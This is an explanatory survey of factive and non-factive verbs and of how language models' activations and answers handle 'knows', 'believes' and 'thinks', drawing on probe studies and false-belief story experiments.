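Someone who uses a *factive* verb also takes for granted that the clause after it is true, even when she negates the sentence, turns it into a question or puts it after "if". "Regret" is a standard example. Someone who says "Anna doesn't regret that she sold her car" still takes for granted that Anna sold it. The linguists Paul and Carol Kiparsky introduced the term in *Fact* (1970).

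Linguists call a claim that a speaker takes for granted in this way a *presupposition*. They say it *projects* when the speaker still takes it for granted after the sentence is put inside a larger structure, such as a negation. *Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?* (Azin, Dumitrescu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Theo stopped smoking", which presupposes that Theo used to smoke. The negated sentence, "Theo didn't stop smoking", presupposes the same thing.

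The usual tests put a verb into four kinds of sentence and check whether the speaker of each one has implied that the money is missing.

| Kind of sentence | know | prove | believe | say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative ("Anna knows that the money is missing.") | yes | yes | no | no |
| Negated ("Anna doesn't know that …") | yes | no | no | no |
| Question ("Does Anna know that …?") | yes | no | no | no |
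| Conditional ("If Anna knows that …, she will call the police.") | yes | no | no | no |

"Know" is factive, "prove" is veridical but not factive, and "believe" and "say" are neither. Some linguists call every verb that fails the negation test non-factive, so *Polish Natural Language Inference and Factivity* (2022) lists "turn out" with "say", "think" and "believe". But "it turned out that the money was missing" implies that the money was missing. For experiments on belief, it is more useful to reserve "non-factive" for verbs that don't imply whether their content is true.

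Whether a verb is factive depends on the grammar used with it, as the "remember" examples in *Lexicosyntactic Inference in Neural Models* (2018) show. "Jo remembered that Bo left" and "Jo didn't remember that Bo left" both imply that Bo left, so "remember that" is factive. "Bo remembered to leave" also implies that Bo left, but "Bo didn't remember to leave" implies that Bo stayed. Lauri Karttunen called verbs with this reversing pattern, such as "remember to" and "manage to", *implicative*.

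In *Some Observations on Factivity* (1971), Karttunen also found that some factive verbs sometimes lose their presupposition. Someone who begins "If I later regret that I lied" has admitted to lying, whereas "If I later discover that I lied" leaves the matter open. "Know" can behave like "discover", as in "If I knew that the shop was open, I would go", which doesn't presuppose that the shop is open. Experimenters who want "know" to be reliably factive should therefore use the third person and avoid hypothetical conditionals.

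A language model may judge presuppositions much as people do without tracking presuppositions as such. Azin and colleagues fine-tuned four fairly small models to judge what conditional sentences presuppose. The models broadly agreed with people, but an analysis of which words influenced them suggested shallow pattern matching. The presuppositions in that study came from "again" and from possessives like "his wife", so the result is a reason for caution about "knows", not direct evidence.

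### Is "know" really factive?

People sometimes say "know" about things that turn out to be false. *Belief in the Machine* (2024) gives examples such as "I knew I was going to die out there", from a speaker who evidently survived. Allan Hazlett, in *The Myth of Factive Verbs* (2010), takes such uses literally. He argues that the ordinary verb "know" doesn't require its content to be true, and that listeners usually infer its truth from general norms of conversation.

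The most common reply is that the speaker has adopted an earlier point of view, so that the sentence means roughly "I was certain at the time." Philosophers call this *protagonist projection*. Wesley Buckwalter tested the idea on ordinary English speakers, and many of them, given the option, preferred to say that the person only *thought* she knew. Such sentences are also much harder to accept in the present tense. "Anna knows that the shop is open, but it's closed" sounds like a contradiction. If the truth of the content were only a conversational hint, speakers could normally withdraw it without seeming to contradict themselves. The prompts in *Belief in the Machine* are in the present tense and have no surrounding story, so the factive reading is the natural one.

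Even if this reply succeeds, it leaves a problem for experiments. Stories about false beliefs often use the past tense and follow one character's point of view. In such a story, readers might well accept "Noor knew that the pitcher held oat milk" after the coworker has swapped the milk, taking "knew" to mean "was sure".

Judith Degen and Judith Tonhauser raise a different doubt in *Are There Factive Predicates?* (2022). They put 20 verbs and similar expressions into sentences such as questions, and asked people how certain the speaker seemed that the clause introduced by the verb was true. The ratings formed a continuum, with no separate group of high-rated factive verbs, and some expressions that linguists class as non-factive scored as high as some supposed factives. Julian Grove and Aaron Steven White reply that there could still be a sharp distinction. If people read a verb as factive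 on some occasions and not on others, its average rating will fall in between, and Grove and White's statistical models fit the ratings better on that assumption.

Both sides accept that "know" and "think" differ greatly on average, but they disagree about whether "know", "discover" and "regret" share a single property. A researcher who looks for one "factivity direction" common to all three verbs assumes that they do.

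### What "thinks" suggests about its content

"Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" can be true whether or not Bo went, but a listener may still infer something from the speaker's choice of "thinks". *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) compares this sentence with "Alex knows that Bo went to the store." A speaker who is certain that Bo went would normally use "knows", so "thinks" suggests that she isn't certain or that she believes Bo didn't go. Linguists call this inference an *anti-presupposition*.

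In *An Epistemic Step for Anti-Presuppositions* (2008), Emmanuel Chemla worked out how strong the conclusion can be. Suppose Ben says "Anna thinks the cup is blue." The reasoning is roughly as follows.

1. Speakers should prefer the expression with the stronger presupposition when that presupposition is acceptable. "Knows" presupposes that the cup is blue, and "thinks" doesn't.
2. Ben used "thinks", so he didn't regard that presupposition as acceptable.
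3. If his listener would have taken his word about the cup, the only obstacle was Ben's own opinion. So Ben doesn't believe that the cup is blue.
4. If Ben has an opinion, perhaps because he is looking at the cup, he believes that it isn't blue.

Without the assumption in the last step, the listener can conclude only that Ben isn't convinced. Ben can also cancel the suggestion by adding "and she's right." The argument also depends on the assumption that Anna would know the cup was blue if it were. If she only guessed, "thinks" is the appropriate verb even if the cup is blue.

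Some behaviour fits this account. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* reports that both people and models lean towards attributing a false belief when the question contains "thinks". For models, a simpler explanation is that "thinks" may occur often in training texts about characters who are wrong. Other evidence conflicts with this account. *Exploring Transitivity in Neural NLI Models through Veridicality* (2021) reports that people tend to judge the content true whether or not the verb is veridical, even for "Someone believed that something happened."

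Both findings can be right. In a false-belief story, the reader already knows where the object is, and "thinks" marks a contrast with that knowledge. A sentence on its own gives no sign that the speaker knows better, and people often use belief reports just to pass on information. For example, someone may answer "Ben thinks so" when asked whether the shop is open. An experimenter therefore can't assume that a bare sentence with "believes" is neutral about whether the belief is true.

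### Everything the swap changes

Replacing "believes" with "knows" settles the truth of the content, which "believes" leaves open, and commits the speaker to it. These two changes usually occur together, but quotation can separate them. If a character who always lies says "Anna knows that the cup is blue", he has committed himself to the cup being blue, but the reader should expect another colour.

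The kind of mental state changes as well. Suppose Anna reads the time from a stopped clock that happens to be right. She has a true belief about the time, but most philosophers would say she doesn't know it. So "knows" implies something about Anna's grounds, and often her confidence, beyond the truth of her belief.

Finally, changing the verb also changes the grammar. "Anna knows whether the shop is open" is grammatical, but "Anna believes whether the shop is open" is not. *Beyond knowing that* (2016) describes it as a striking fact that, across languages, the equivalents of "know", "forget", "see" and "remember" can introduce questions but those of "believe" cannot. *Automatic Extraction of Clausal Embedding Based on Large-Scale English Text Data* (2025) looked for counterexamples among 497,684 uses of "believe". Its software labelled 19,787 (about 4%) as introducing a question, but most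 of those inspected were errors.

Paul Egré and other linguists have tried to explain the pattern by factivity. The known exceptions include "say", which can take "whether" without being factive, and "regret", which can't despite being factive. Another proposal is based on negation. "I don't believe John is nice" usually means "I believe John isn't nice", and verbs that allow this shift don't seem to introduce questions. "Know" doesn't allow it. Listeners who hear that Anna doesn't believe the cup is blue will take her to think it is some other colour, but if she doesn't know that it is blue, she may have no view at all. Negating both sentences thus changes what they attribute to Anna, so it isn't a harmless control.

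These grammatical differences probably affect activations before the content begins. A model should give "whether", "who" and "how" much more probability after "Anna knows" than after "Anna believes". Adding "that" to both sentences makes the likely next words more similar, but later tokens can still attend to the verb.

### The missing combination

The standard way to separate two factors is to build all four combinations. That isn't possible here.

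| | The cup is blue. | The cup is red. |
|---|---|---|
| Anna believes that the cup is blue. | true belief | false belief |
| Anna knows that the cup is blue. | knowledge | contradiction |

With only three combinations (false belief, true belief and knowledge), researchers can still make two comparisons that each change one factor. Comparing true belief with false belief shows the effect of truth after "believes", and comparing knowledge with true belief shows the effect of changing the verb when the content is true. A researcher who compares "knows" sentences with the usual false-belief items changes both factors, so the result mixes the two effects. Researchers can't test whether truth has the same effect after "knows" as after "believes", because that would require a case of knowing something false.

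Given "The cup is red. Anna knows that the cup is blue", a model may process the text as containing a mistake, as implying that someone repainted the cup, or as using "knows" to mean "is certain". Its activations would then reflect how it handles the contradiction.

"Anna knows whether the cup is blue" comes closer, since it is compatible with either colour. However, it no longer attributes to Anna the claim that the cup is blue, and it has no counterpart with "believes", because "believes whether" is ungrammatical. "Rightly believes" and "wrongly believes" keep the verb and make explicit whether the content is true, but the adverbs introduce a new lexical confound.

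### Knowledge as a mental state

On the traditional analysis, to know something is to have a belief that is true and meets further conditions, such as being well justified. The mental part of knowledge is therefore just belief, and the rest concerns the world and Anna's relation to it. If that is right, a representation of believing should also respond to "knows", and any difference between the two verbs should come from the added conditions.

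Timothy Williamson rejects this picture in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), arguing that knowledge is a mental state in its own right. On his view, it is the most general state that someone can have only towards truths, and seeing or remembering that something is so is a way of knowing it. One objection is that Anna's knowledge depends on the cup, while a mental state should depend on Anna alone. Williamson answers that the contents of ordinary beliefs also depend on a person's surroundings, and that people are often wrong about their own minds.

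He also argues that knowledge explains behaviour better than true belief does. A burglar searches a house all night for a diamond. If he had only a true belief that it was there, based on a false clue, he might have discovered that the clue was false and left. If he knew the diamond was there, his persistence is easier to understand. Critics reply that a firm, well-supported belief would explain it equally well.

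The dispute affects how a researcher should label her data. Most philosophers on both sides accept that someone who knows something also believes it. A frame probe classifies each clause as belief or reality, but "Anna knows that the cup is blue" both attributes a belief to Anna and presents its content as real. Either label fits, so the researcher can't use such sentences to evaluate the probe until she has decided what the labels mean.

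*Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) models human reasoning about minds with a small programming language called memo, in which "knows" and "thinks" are separate commands. The paper applies memo to a classic task in which a child sees that a candy box contains a pencil and has to predict what a friend outside the room will expect to find. The program has a variable for the contents of the box, set to "pencil". The "knows" command gives the friend access to that variable, so the friend expects a pencil. The "thinks" command builds a second model with its own box, whose contents can be set to "candy", so the program can give the adult answer, candy. A reduced memo without "thinks" answers that the friend will expect a pencil, as three-year-olds typically do.

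The "knows" command also needs fewer computing resources, because it requires only a pointer to existing information. The 24 example models in memo's documentation use "knows" 87 times and "thinks" 43 times. Chandra and colleagues consider this consistent with the 2021 argument by Phillips and colleagues that knowledge is the more basic concept in human psychology and that belief develops later. However, programmers' habits are weak evidence about minds, and Chandra and colleagues present memo as only one possible candidate.

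Their work doesn't examine the activations of language models, but it suggests a test. A researcher could give a model a story in which the cup is blue, Anna knows what colour it is, and Ben independently believes that it is blue, then use interchange to change the model's record of the real colour to red. If "knows" works as a pointer, the answer about Anna should become "red", while the answer about Ben should remain "blue". The value slot that Steele and colleagues found doesn't settle whether "knows" works this way. Belief and reality share that slot in that the same directions hold the colour in both kinds of clause, but each clause has its own token, which may hold its own copy of the colour.

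### The difference between the verbs as a truth direction

Suppose a researcher averages a model's activations over sentences like "Anna knows that the cup is blue", does the same for sentences with "believes", and subtracts one average from the other. Suppose also that one component of the activations represents whether the clause after "that" is true, with a value of +1 if the text makes it true, −1 if the text makes it false and 0 if the text leaves it open. The size of this component in the difference depends on which sentences she uses.

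| Sentences compared | Average, "knows" | Average, "believes" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other information about the cup | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Half of the beliefs true, half false | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| All of the beliefs false | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Content true in every sentence | +1 | +1 | 0 |

In the first three designs, the result contains a *truth direction*, a direction along which true and false claims separate. The result might therefore distinguish the two verbs perfectly without representing anything about knowledge. A researcher could check this by applying it to plain statements such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain". If it separates these too, it responds to truth even when the sentence mentions no one's mental state. The last design removes the difference in truth, but the sentences still differ in the verb and the kind of mental state. It also makes the "believes"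 sentences slightly odd, because a speaker who has just said that the cup is blue would more naturally use "knows".

There is good evidence that truth directions exist. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, recorded activations for factual statements such as "The city of Bhopal is in India", together with negated versions. Classifiers trained only on affirmative statements had failed on negated ones in earlier work, and they explain why with the formula

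**a** ≈ **μ** + τ**t**_G + τ*p***t**_P.

Here **a** is the activation for a statement and **μ** is the average activation for its topic. τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Truth moves the activation along **t**_G + **t**_P for affirmative statements and along **t**_G − **t**_P for negated ones. A classifier trained only on affirmative statements learns a mixture of the two directions, and the **t**_P part points the wrong way for negated statements. The general direction **t**_G separated true from false statements of both kinds with a score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The same structure appeared in several models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

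A direction obtained from affirmative "knows" and "believes" sentences would probably contain this mixture too. In "Anna believes that the cup is blue", the word "blue" ends both the whole report and its content, "the cup is blue". If Anna's belief is false, the report is true but its content is false. A truth direction read at "blue" could follow the truth of either. Experimenters can find out which by keeping the verb "believes" and independently varying whether the story says that Anna believes the cup is blue and whether it says that the cup is blue.

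### Truth directions shift with context

Truth directions are sensitive to the surrounding text, so "knows" may affect them. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) studied four models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. They use "belief directions" to mean directions for what the model itself seems to treat as true, with no character involved. They gave the models school science questions, sometimes preceded by relevant premises, and used probes to estimate whether the model represented a proposed answer as true.

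One probe on Llama-2-7B, trained without premises, gave an average probability of 0.50 when the test items also had no premises. With premises, the average rose to 0.78 for correct answers and fell to 0.24 for incorrect ones. When the prompt called the premises incorrect, the averages moved back toward 0.50, to 0.59 and 0.41. The probe was therefore sensitive to what the text asserted, as it would have to be for a factive verb to affect it.

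Irrelevant text also moved the same probe's output. Premises made of random characters moved it 1.04 times as much as the real premises did, and unrelated premises moved it 0.90 times as much. Training a probe with premises present reduced these ratios to between 0.5 and 0.6. So if adding "Anna knows that" shifts a sentence along a truth direction, the shift may have nothing to do with factivity. Comparing "knows" with "believes" is safer than comparing it with no introduction, because both verbs add text, though the added text may not have the same effect in both cases.

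Schouten and colleagues also shifted the activations for premises along these directions in Llama-2-13B. Making a premise "less true" lowered the probability of conclusions that followed from it by up to about ten percentage points. A similar experiment could show whether a model uses the fact that what someone knows is true. If it does, shifting the premise "Anna knows that the cup is blue" should change the probability of "The cup is not red", and the change should be smaller if the premise says she only believes it.

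Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, asked whether the direction itself rotates. In four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters, they had the model support or refute a statement and subtracted the activation for the false response from that for the true one. They did this once with a context, such as a fact-checking article, and once without. With **v**_c and **v**_n for the two resulting vectors, the angle between them is

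θ = arccos(**v**_c · **v**_n / (‖**v**_c‖ ‖**v**_n‖)).

The two vectors were nearly at right angles in early layers. They were most closely aligned in the middle layers, around layer 15 in the two larger models, but never pointed in exactly the same direction. In some datasets, they diverged again in later layers.

The rotation was greater when the context contradicted what the model had learned in training. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a contradicting context produced an angle 22 degrees larger than random characters of the same length, while for an agreeing context the difference was only 2 degrees. Each vector also includes the difference between supporting and refuting a statement, so it doesn't isolate truth. Still, a truth probe fitted on isolated facts may fail on stories about Anna simply because the direction has turned. It would be better to fit the probe on plain statements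 about the cup in the same stories before applying it to "knows" and "believes".

The truth of a statement can affect a model's activations even when the verb stays the same. In *Internal Verdicts Track Evidence*, Leyva-Vázquez, Matheu Pérez and Smarandache (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B prompts that began "I believe", followed by either a common myth or a true statement. They then estimated which words the model's intermediate activations inclined it to produce. Compared with true beliefs, myths shifted the balance from words such as "true" and "correct" towards words such as "false" and "wrong", by a factor of about 4 to 10. The experiment used only 20 items of each kind and one small model. An earlier round seemed to show that false beliefs made the model hedge, but the effect disappeared when true beliefs were tested in the same wording. A comparison of "knows" and "believes" could easily make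 the same mistake of attributing an effect of wording to falsehood.

### The comparison nobody has made

No published study appears to compare a model's activations for factive and non-factive verbs applied to the same content. The proposal that subtracting "believes" activations from "knows" activations gives a truth direction therefore remains untested.

The nearest experiment is a steering study of OLMo-2-7B-Instruct by Kouwenhoven and colleagues. For each of 12 stories about a moved object, they compared prompts ending in a phrase like "thinks the book is in the" with prompts ending in a phrase like "goes to get the book from the". They subtracted the last-token activations to get a "think vector", leaving out the story under test each time. Adding this vector in layers 10 to 12 to prompts with the action wording shifted the model's answers towards the object's old location. This made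 the model more accurate on false-belief stories and less accurate on the matching true-belief stories.

An anti-presupposition would have this effect, because the vector would include the hint that the character is wrong. A learned association between "thinks" and stories in which characters are wrong would have the same effect. Besides the verb, the prompts differ in their prepositions, and only one of them describes an action. Kouwenhoven and colleagues recommend testing other verbs, such as "believe" and "assume". Testing "knows" would be even more informative, because it names a mental state, as "thinks" does, but shouldn't suggest that the character is mistaken.

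*Mechanist* (2026) reports "belief heads", attention heads involved in separating facts from attributed beliefs, and traces their formation during the training of Pythia-1B. It compares questions about a fact with questions about the same fact after the text has given someone a conflicting belief, so frame and truth again change together.

A direct test is possible despite the missing combination, because negation separates knowledge from truth. If Anna doesn't know that the cup is blue, the cup is still blue. "Is right that" also helps, because it implies that its content is true, while its negation implies that the content is false. The table gives the scores to expect on new sentences if the computed difference between "knows" and "believes" is a truth direction, a representation of knowledge or a detector for the word "knows".

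| New sentence | Truth of the content | Anna's knowledge | The word "know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna does know that the cup is blue. | high | high | high |
| Anna doesn't know that the cup is blue. | high | low | high |
| Anna is right that the cup is blue. | high | uncertain | low |
| Anna isn't right that the cup is blue. | low | low | low |

"Does know" keeps the verb form the same in the first two sentences. The second is the most useful because the truth of the content and Anna's knowledge predict opposite scores for it. A low score would be ambiguous if the direction was derived only from affirmative sentences, since the polarity effect that Bürger and colleagues describe could lower it too. The researcher should also test negated plain statements, such as "The cup is not red" in a story where the cup is blue. If those score high and "doesn't know" scores low, the direction carries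 information about Anna's knowledge beyond the truth of the content.

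## How "thinks", "believes" and "knows" change model answers

The verb in a belief report can change a model's answers as well as its activations. Researchers have tested the effect of "thinks" on dozens of models and several hundred people, using stories about a moved object. The word makes models and people more likely to name the object's old location. Some models show this effect even when the character watched the move.

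### The passages and the first result

Most of this work uses stories from *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (Trott, Jones and colleagues, 2022). In one of them, David stores some wine in the garage and Marta later moves it to the fridge. David watches her move it in the true-belief version, but is out buying snacks in the false-belief version. The passage ends with an unfinished sentence, either "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the". Each of the 12 stories has 16 versions, which makes 192 passages. The versions also vary which location comes first and last, so a model can't succeed by always naming the last one.

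For each passage, the researchers compare the probabilities that a model gives to the two locations:

log-odds = log *p*(old location) − log *p*(new location).

A positive value means that the model prefers the garage, which is right if David was out and wrong if he watched.

Trott and colleagues tested a version of GPT-3, which gave the right location a higher probability than the wrong one in 74.5% of passages. The log-odds of the old location depended on what David had seen and on the wording of the final sentence. Replacing "thinks" with the action wording lowered them by 2.93, which divides the odds by about 19.

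People did better, but the margin depends on which participants are counted. Trott and colleagues recruited 1,156 people online and gave each of them one passage. They kept 613 and excluded most of the others for failing check questions about where the object really was at the start and end of the story. The remaining participants were right 82.7% of the time, compared with 55.8% before exclusions. Three quarters of the wrong answers to the check questions named neither location, so inattention probably explains many of the failures.

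### Forty-one models and 613 people

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* repeated the test on 41 open models from five families and reanalysed the responses of the same 613 people. It describes the action wording as "John looks for the book in the", but the original passages have "goes to get". For each model, a regression predicted whether it would choose the old location. The coefficient for the final sentence's wording is the change in the log-odds of that choice when the action wording replaces "thinks", with the other features of the passage held constant.

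This coefficient averaged −1.6 in the models and was −1.02 in people. If half of a group of readers would name the old location after "thinks", a coefficient of −1.02 means that about 27% would name it after the action wording. The models' average is somewhat misleading because a few had extreme coefficients, and the full range was −11.67 to 1.5. The median model's coefficient was −1.08, very close to the value for people, which fell at the 49th percentile of the models.

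What the character saw, by contrast, influenced people's answers more than those of any of the 41 models, and only 14 of the models responded to it reliably. The best of them chose the right location in 74.5% of passages, no more often than GPT-3 had. The study also tested seven larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters. All seven responded to what the character saw, but the best scored 73.4%, and all showed the verb effect too.

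*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* suggests that models can learn the association between "thinks" and false beliefs from text alone. Following who saw what requires a representation of the situation, which may be harder to learn from text. This seems plausible, but the close match between the median model and people offers only limited support, because the models vary so widely that many possible human values would have fallen well within their range. Even an exact match wouldn't show a shared cause, since people might reason about why the speaker avoided "knows" while models rely on an association between words.

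### How one bias produces a crossover

Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 17 models on the same passages and report that "thinks" raised accuracy on false-belief passages and lowered it on true-belief passages, while the action wording did the reverse. They give detailed results for the OLMo 2 family at the end of its initial training. Because the model chooses between two locations, their accuracy figures can be converted into the share of passages in which it chose the old one. A perfect model would choose the old location in 0% of passages where David sees the move and 100% of passages where he misses it.

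| Model | Action wording, David sees | Action wording, David misses | "Thinks", David sees | "Thinks", David misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 23% | 25% | 25% | 29% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0% | 4% | 31% | 56% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 10% | 54% | 81% | 94% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 25% | 83% | 65% | 98% |

The 13-billion-parameter model scored 94% on false-belief passages with "thinks", but it also gave the false-belief answer in 81% of the passages where David watched the move, so the high score isn't good evidence that it reasons well about beliefs. The verb affected this model's answers more than the story did. When David saw the move, switching from the action wording to "thinks" raised the share of false-belief answers from 10% to 81%. Keeping the action wording but having David miss the move raised it from 10% to 54%. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the story had the larger effect, raising the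 share by 58 points, compared with 40 for the verb.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues interpret the crossover as an interaction between the learned pattern of false-belief stories and the presence of a verb like "thinks". A simpler account, in which the two effects only add, also fits. Suppose the story contributes +1 to the log-odds of the old location if David missed the move and −1 if he saw it, and the wording contributes +2 for "thinks" and −2 for the action. The total is then positive for both passages with "thinks" (3 and 1) and negative for both with the action wording (−1 and −3), so the model favors the old location in the first pair and the new location in the second. It would be right on false beliefs with "thinks" and on true beliefs with the action wording, and wrong on the other two. Accuracy would cross over completely even though the verb has no effect on how the model processes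 the story.

Differences in measurement may also explain why two studies disagree about the effect of model size. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* found stronger verb effects in larger models, whereas Kouwenhoven and colleagues found about the same effect at every size. But Kouwenhoven and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy averaged over false-belief and true-belief passages. A verb that pushes answers towards the old location raises accuracy on false-belief passages and lowers it on true-belief ones, so much of the effect cancels out in the average.

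There is also some evidence of a real interaction. Trott and colleagues reported that what the character saw changed GPT-3's log-odds more after the action wording than after "thinks". In that model, "thinks" appears to have weakened the story's influence as well as shifting the answer in one direction.

In the 17 models, training to follow instructions improved accuracy on false beliefs with the action wording, which made the crossover smaller. Further training for reasoning made the crossover much larger. However, the test measures the probability of the next word directly, so the reasoning models could not work through the story before answering.

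### A late change in training

In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) tested copies of models saved at different points in training to find out when the effect appears. They studied OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters and four models from the older Pythia family. The largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters but was trained on about 300 billion tokens, compared with 5 trillion for OLMo 2 13B. The Pythia model stayed near chance throughout training, so size alone isn't enough to produce above-chance answers on these stories.

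In OLMo 2 13B, the strong response to "thinks" appeared near the end of the first and longest stage of training. Accuracy on true-belief passages with "thinks" suddenly fell below chance, and at about the same time accuracy on false-belief passages with the action wording rose above chance. The timing suggests a common cause, as does the fact that both changes move answers towards the old location. The model may have learned something about characters who miss events, or it may have become more likely to name the old location in any story of this form. The second possibility would explain the drop in accuracy on true-belief passages without further assumptions.

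The later stages of training didn't remove the problem. As the model learned to follow instructions, its accuracy with "thinks" barely changed, although its accuracy on false beliefs with the action wording improved markedly.

Rivière and colleagues then changed the name in the final sentence from David to Marta, who moved the wine herself and so knows where it is in every passage. Yet after "Marta thinks the wine is in the", OLMo 2 13B gave more probability to the garage. The only other model to do this was the smallest Pythia, with 14 million parameters. The wording had more than twice the effect, in log-odds, of whether David saw the move. Whether he saw it should have had no effect, but the model was more likely to get Marta's belief wrong when he had missed it.

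To check whether the model had lost track of objects such as the wine, Rivière and colleagues ran 768 further prompts, such as "At the end of the story, the shovel was in the" and "The person who moved the shovel to the van was". OLMo 2 13B did well on both types. It was poor at naming the character who first put the object away, and tended to name the one who moved it instead. They conclude that the model's picture of the situation is partly incoherent. But the model could report where the object was and who had put it there, and still gave the wrong answer when completing a sentence about where that same person "thinks" it is.

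The study has no human data on the Marta passages. Human readers might also hesitate, since saying that Marta "thinks" the wine is in the fridge when she has just put it there is odd and could suggest that someone has moved it again. But it would be surprising if most of them answered "garage".

### What a "knows" condition would add

Like the "think vector" experiment, all these studies compare "thinks" with an action, so they don't isolate the effect of a non-factive verb. The "thinks" wording also adds a full clause about where the wine is, which the action wording lacks.

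The action wording isn't a neutral baseline either. Someone who reads that David goes to get the wine from the fridge will normally assume that the wine is there. The action wording may therefore make models more likely to answer with the true location, and comparing the two wordings can't separate this effect from the effect of "thinks".

Adding the ending "David knows the wine is in the" would keep both the mental state and the clause. A third ending, "By now the wine is in the", would remove only the mental state. For cases where David has watched the move, the table shows the share of old-location answers expected under each of three explanations of the effect.

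| Final sentence | "Thinks" hints that its content is false | Any mental-state verb recalls false-belief stories | The clause "the wine is in the" favours the old location |
|---|---|---|---|
| David thinks the wine is in the | high | high | high |
| David knows the wine is in the | low | high | high |
| By now the wine is in the | low | low | high |

The third explanation looks doubtful for OLMo 2 13B, which usually completed "At the end of the story, the shovel was in the" correctly. The first two remain open. If "knows" gave a low share, a researcher would have to rule out confidence as the cause, because "knows" expresses more confidence than "thinks". She could test for this by adding the prompt "David is sure the wine is in the", which is confident but non-factive.

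The comparison works best in true-belief passages. In a false-belief passage, where David was out when Marta moved the wine from the garage to the fridge, no ending to "David knows the wine is in the" fits the story. The wine is in the fridge, but David has no way of knowing that. He thinks it is still in the garage, so "garage" makes sense only if "knows" means "is sure". The model's choice might show which reading of "knows" fits its answer, but researchers shouldn't score it as right or wrong.

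### When the belief is the user's own

Other experiments include "know" but use isolated statements instead of stories. In an early example, *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models*, Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2023) tested whether models could tell that one sentence follows from another. They then embedded the premise under factive and non-factive expressions. "Anna knows that the dog chased a cat" still implies that the dog chased an animal, but "Anna thinks that the dog chased a cat" doesn't. Both kinds of embedding caused errors in the models of the time, which often treated the two alike and predicted too many or too few implications for both.

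*Belief in the Machine* introduced a larger test called KaBLE, with 13,000 questions in 13 tasks. Two of the tasks differ only in the verb, which makes them a much closer comparison than "thinks" against an action. One asks "I know that X. Is it true that X?" and the other asks "I believe that X. Is it true that X?" The right answer to both depends only on X, because a user who says that she knows something false is mistaken. The paper concludes that models rely partly on such wording when they check facts, and that they lack a firm grasp of the principle that only truths can be known. The second conclusion is harder to accept than the first, because "I know" expresses confidence as well as presupposing truth. A model may also have learned in training whether X is true, so its answers can't show how it would treat "know" if it had no other information.

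For the journal version of their work, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), Suzgun, Gur and colleagues asked 24 models questions of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The answer is yes whether or not X is true, but GPT-4o was right 98.2% of the time when X was true and 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from over 90% to 14.4%. A Nature Asia press release of the same title (2025) gives separate averages for models released before GPT-4o and for those released from GPT-4o onwards.

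| Models | First-person belief ("I believe that …") | Third-person belief ("Mary believes that …") |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 38.6% less likely to acknowledge it if false | 15.5% reduction in accuracy |
| Newer | 34.3% less likely to acknowledge it if false | 1.6% reduction in accuracy |

Both columns use the verb "believes", so the verb can't cause the failure on first-person beliefs. The newer models almost always accepted that Mary holds a false belief, but often denied that the user does. According to Nature Asia, the models corrected the user's facts when they should have acknowledged the belief. Training them to give helpful and accurate answers could easily have this effect, since a correction may help a user who states a falsehood, while Mary isn't part of the conversation.

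This difference matters for research on activations. Most studies of belief directions use third-person reports about characters such as Noor, but Leyva-Vázquez and colleagues used prompts that begin "I believe". Their result on myths might hold only for statements by a user, so researchers should test it with "Mary believes" before applying it to belief reports in general.

### Eighteen ways to state a belief

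Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, extended the same KaBLE question to 18 expressions. They tested 10 open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on 500 true and 500 false claims. For each expression, they calculated the gap, which is accuracy on true claims minus accuracy on false ones. A model that only reported what the user had said would have a gap of zero.

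The gap was +50 points for "I vaguely remember", +49 for "I am certain", +28 for "I believe" and −14.7 for "I seriously doubt". It persisted when Nguyen and Salim moved "Yes" to a different position among the options, so it wasn't an artefact of answer order. It also doesn't depend in any simple way on how confident the user sounds, since the two largest gaps were for a very weak expression and a very strong one. The five largest models were fairly accurate on both true and false claims from "I am 0% confident" to "I am 80% confident". At "100% confident", their accuracy on false claims dropped by 18 to 48 points, while their accuracy on true claims barely changed.

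Nguyen and Salim attribute the gap to *task confusion*, in which the model answers whether X is true when the question is whether the user believes it. This would explain why the gap reverses for "doubt". A model that judges whether the user's attitude is justified will answer yes to "I believe that X" when X is true and to "I seriously doubt that X" when X is false.

They also used another model to classify 9,000 examples of the reasoning that the models wrote before answering. In about 43% of these, the model checked the facts. When the claim was false, models answered correctly 25.1% of the time if they had checked the facts and 75.8% of the time if they hadn't. Fact-checking may not have caused the errors, since some prompts might both encourage it and be harder for other reasons, so Nguyen and Salim varied the instructions. In one version they required the model to check the facts, and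 in another they told it that its job was to answer about the user's stated belief, not to check facts. The table gives the resulting gaps in percentage points, calculated from their averages over the 10 models.

| Expression | No instruction | Fact-checking required | Fact-checking forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| believe, think, suppose, am certain (average) | 37.9 | 47.2 | 13.8 |
| vaguely remember | 49.8 | 58.2 | 27.1 |
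| am 80% confident | 22.0 | 35.8 | 8.5 |
| seriously doubt | −14.7 | −17.6 | −2.5 |

All four gaps widen when the instruction requires fact-checking and narrow when the instruction forbids it. This is good evidence for task confusion. But the instruction that forbids fact-checking also reminds the model what the question is about, so the improvement may come partly from the reminder.

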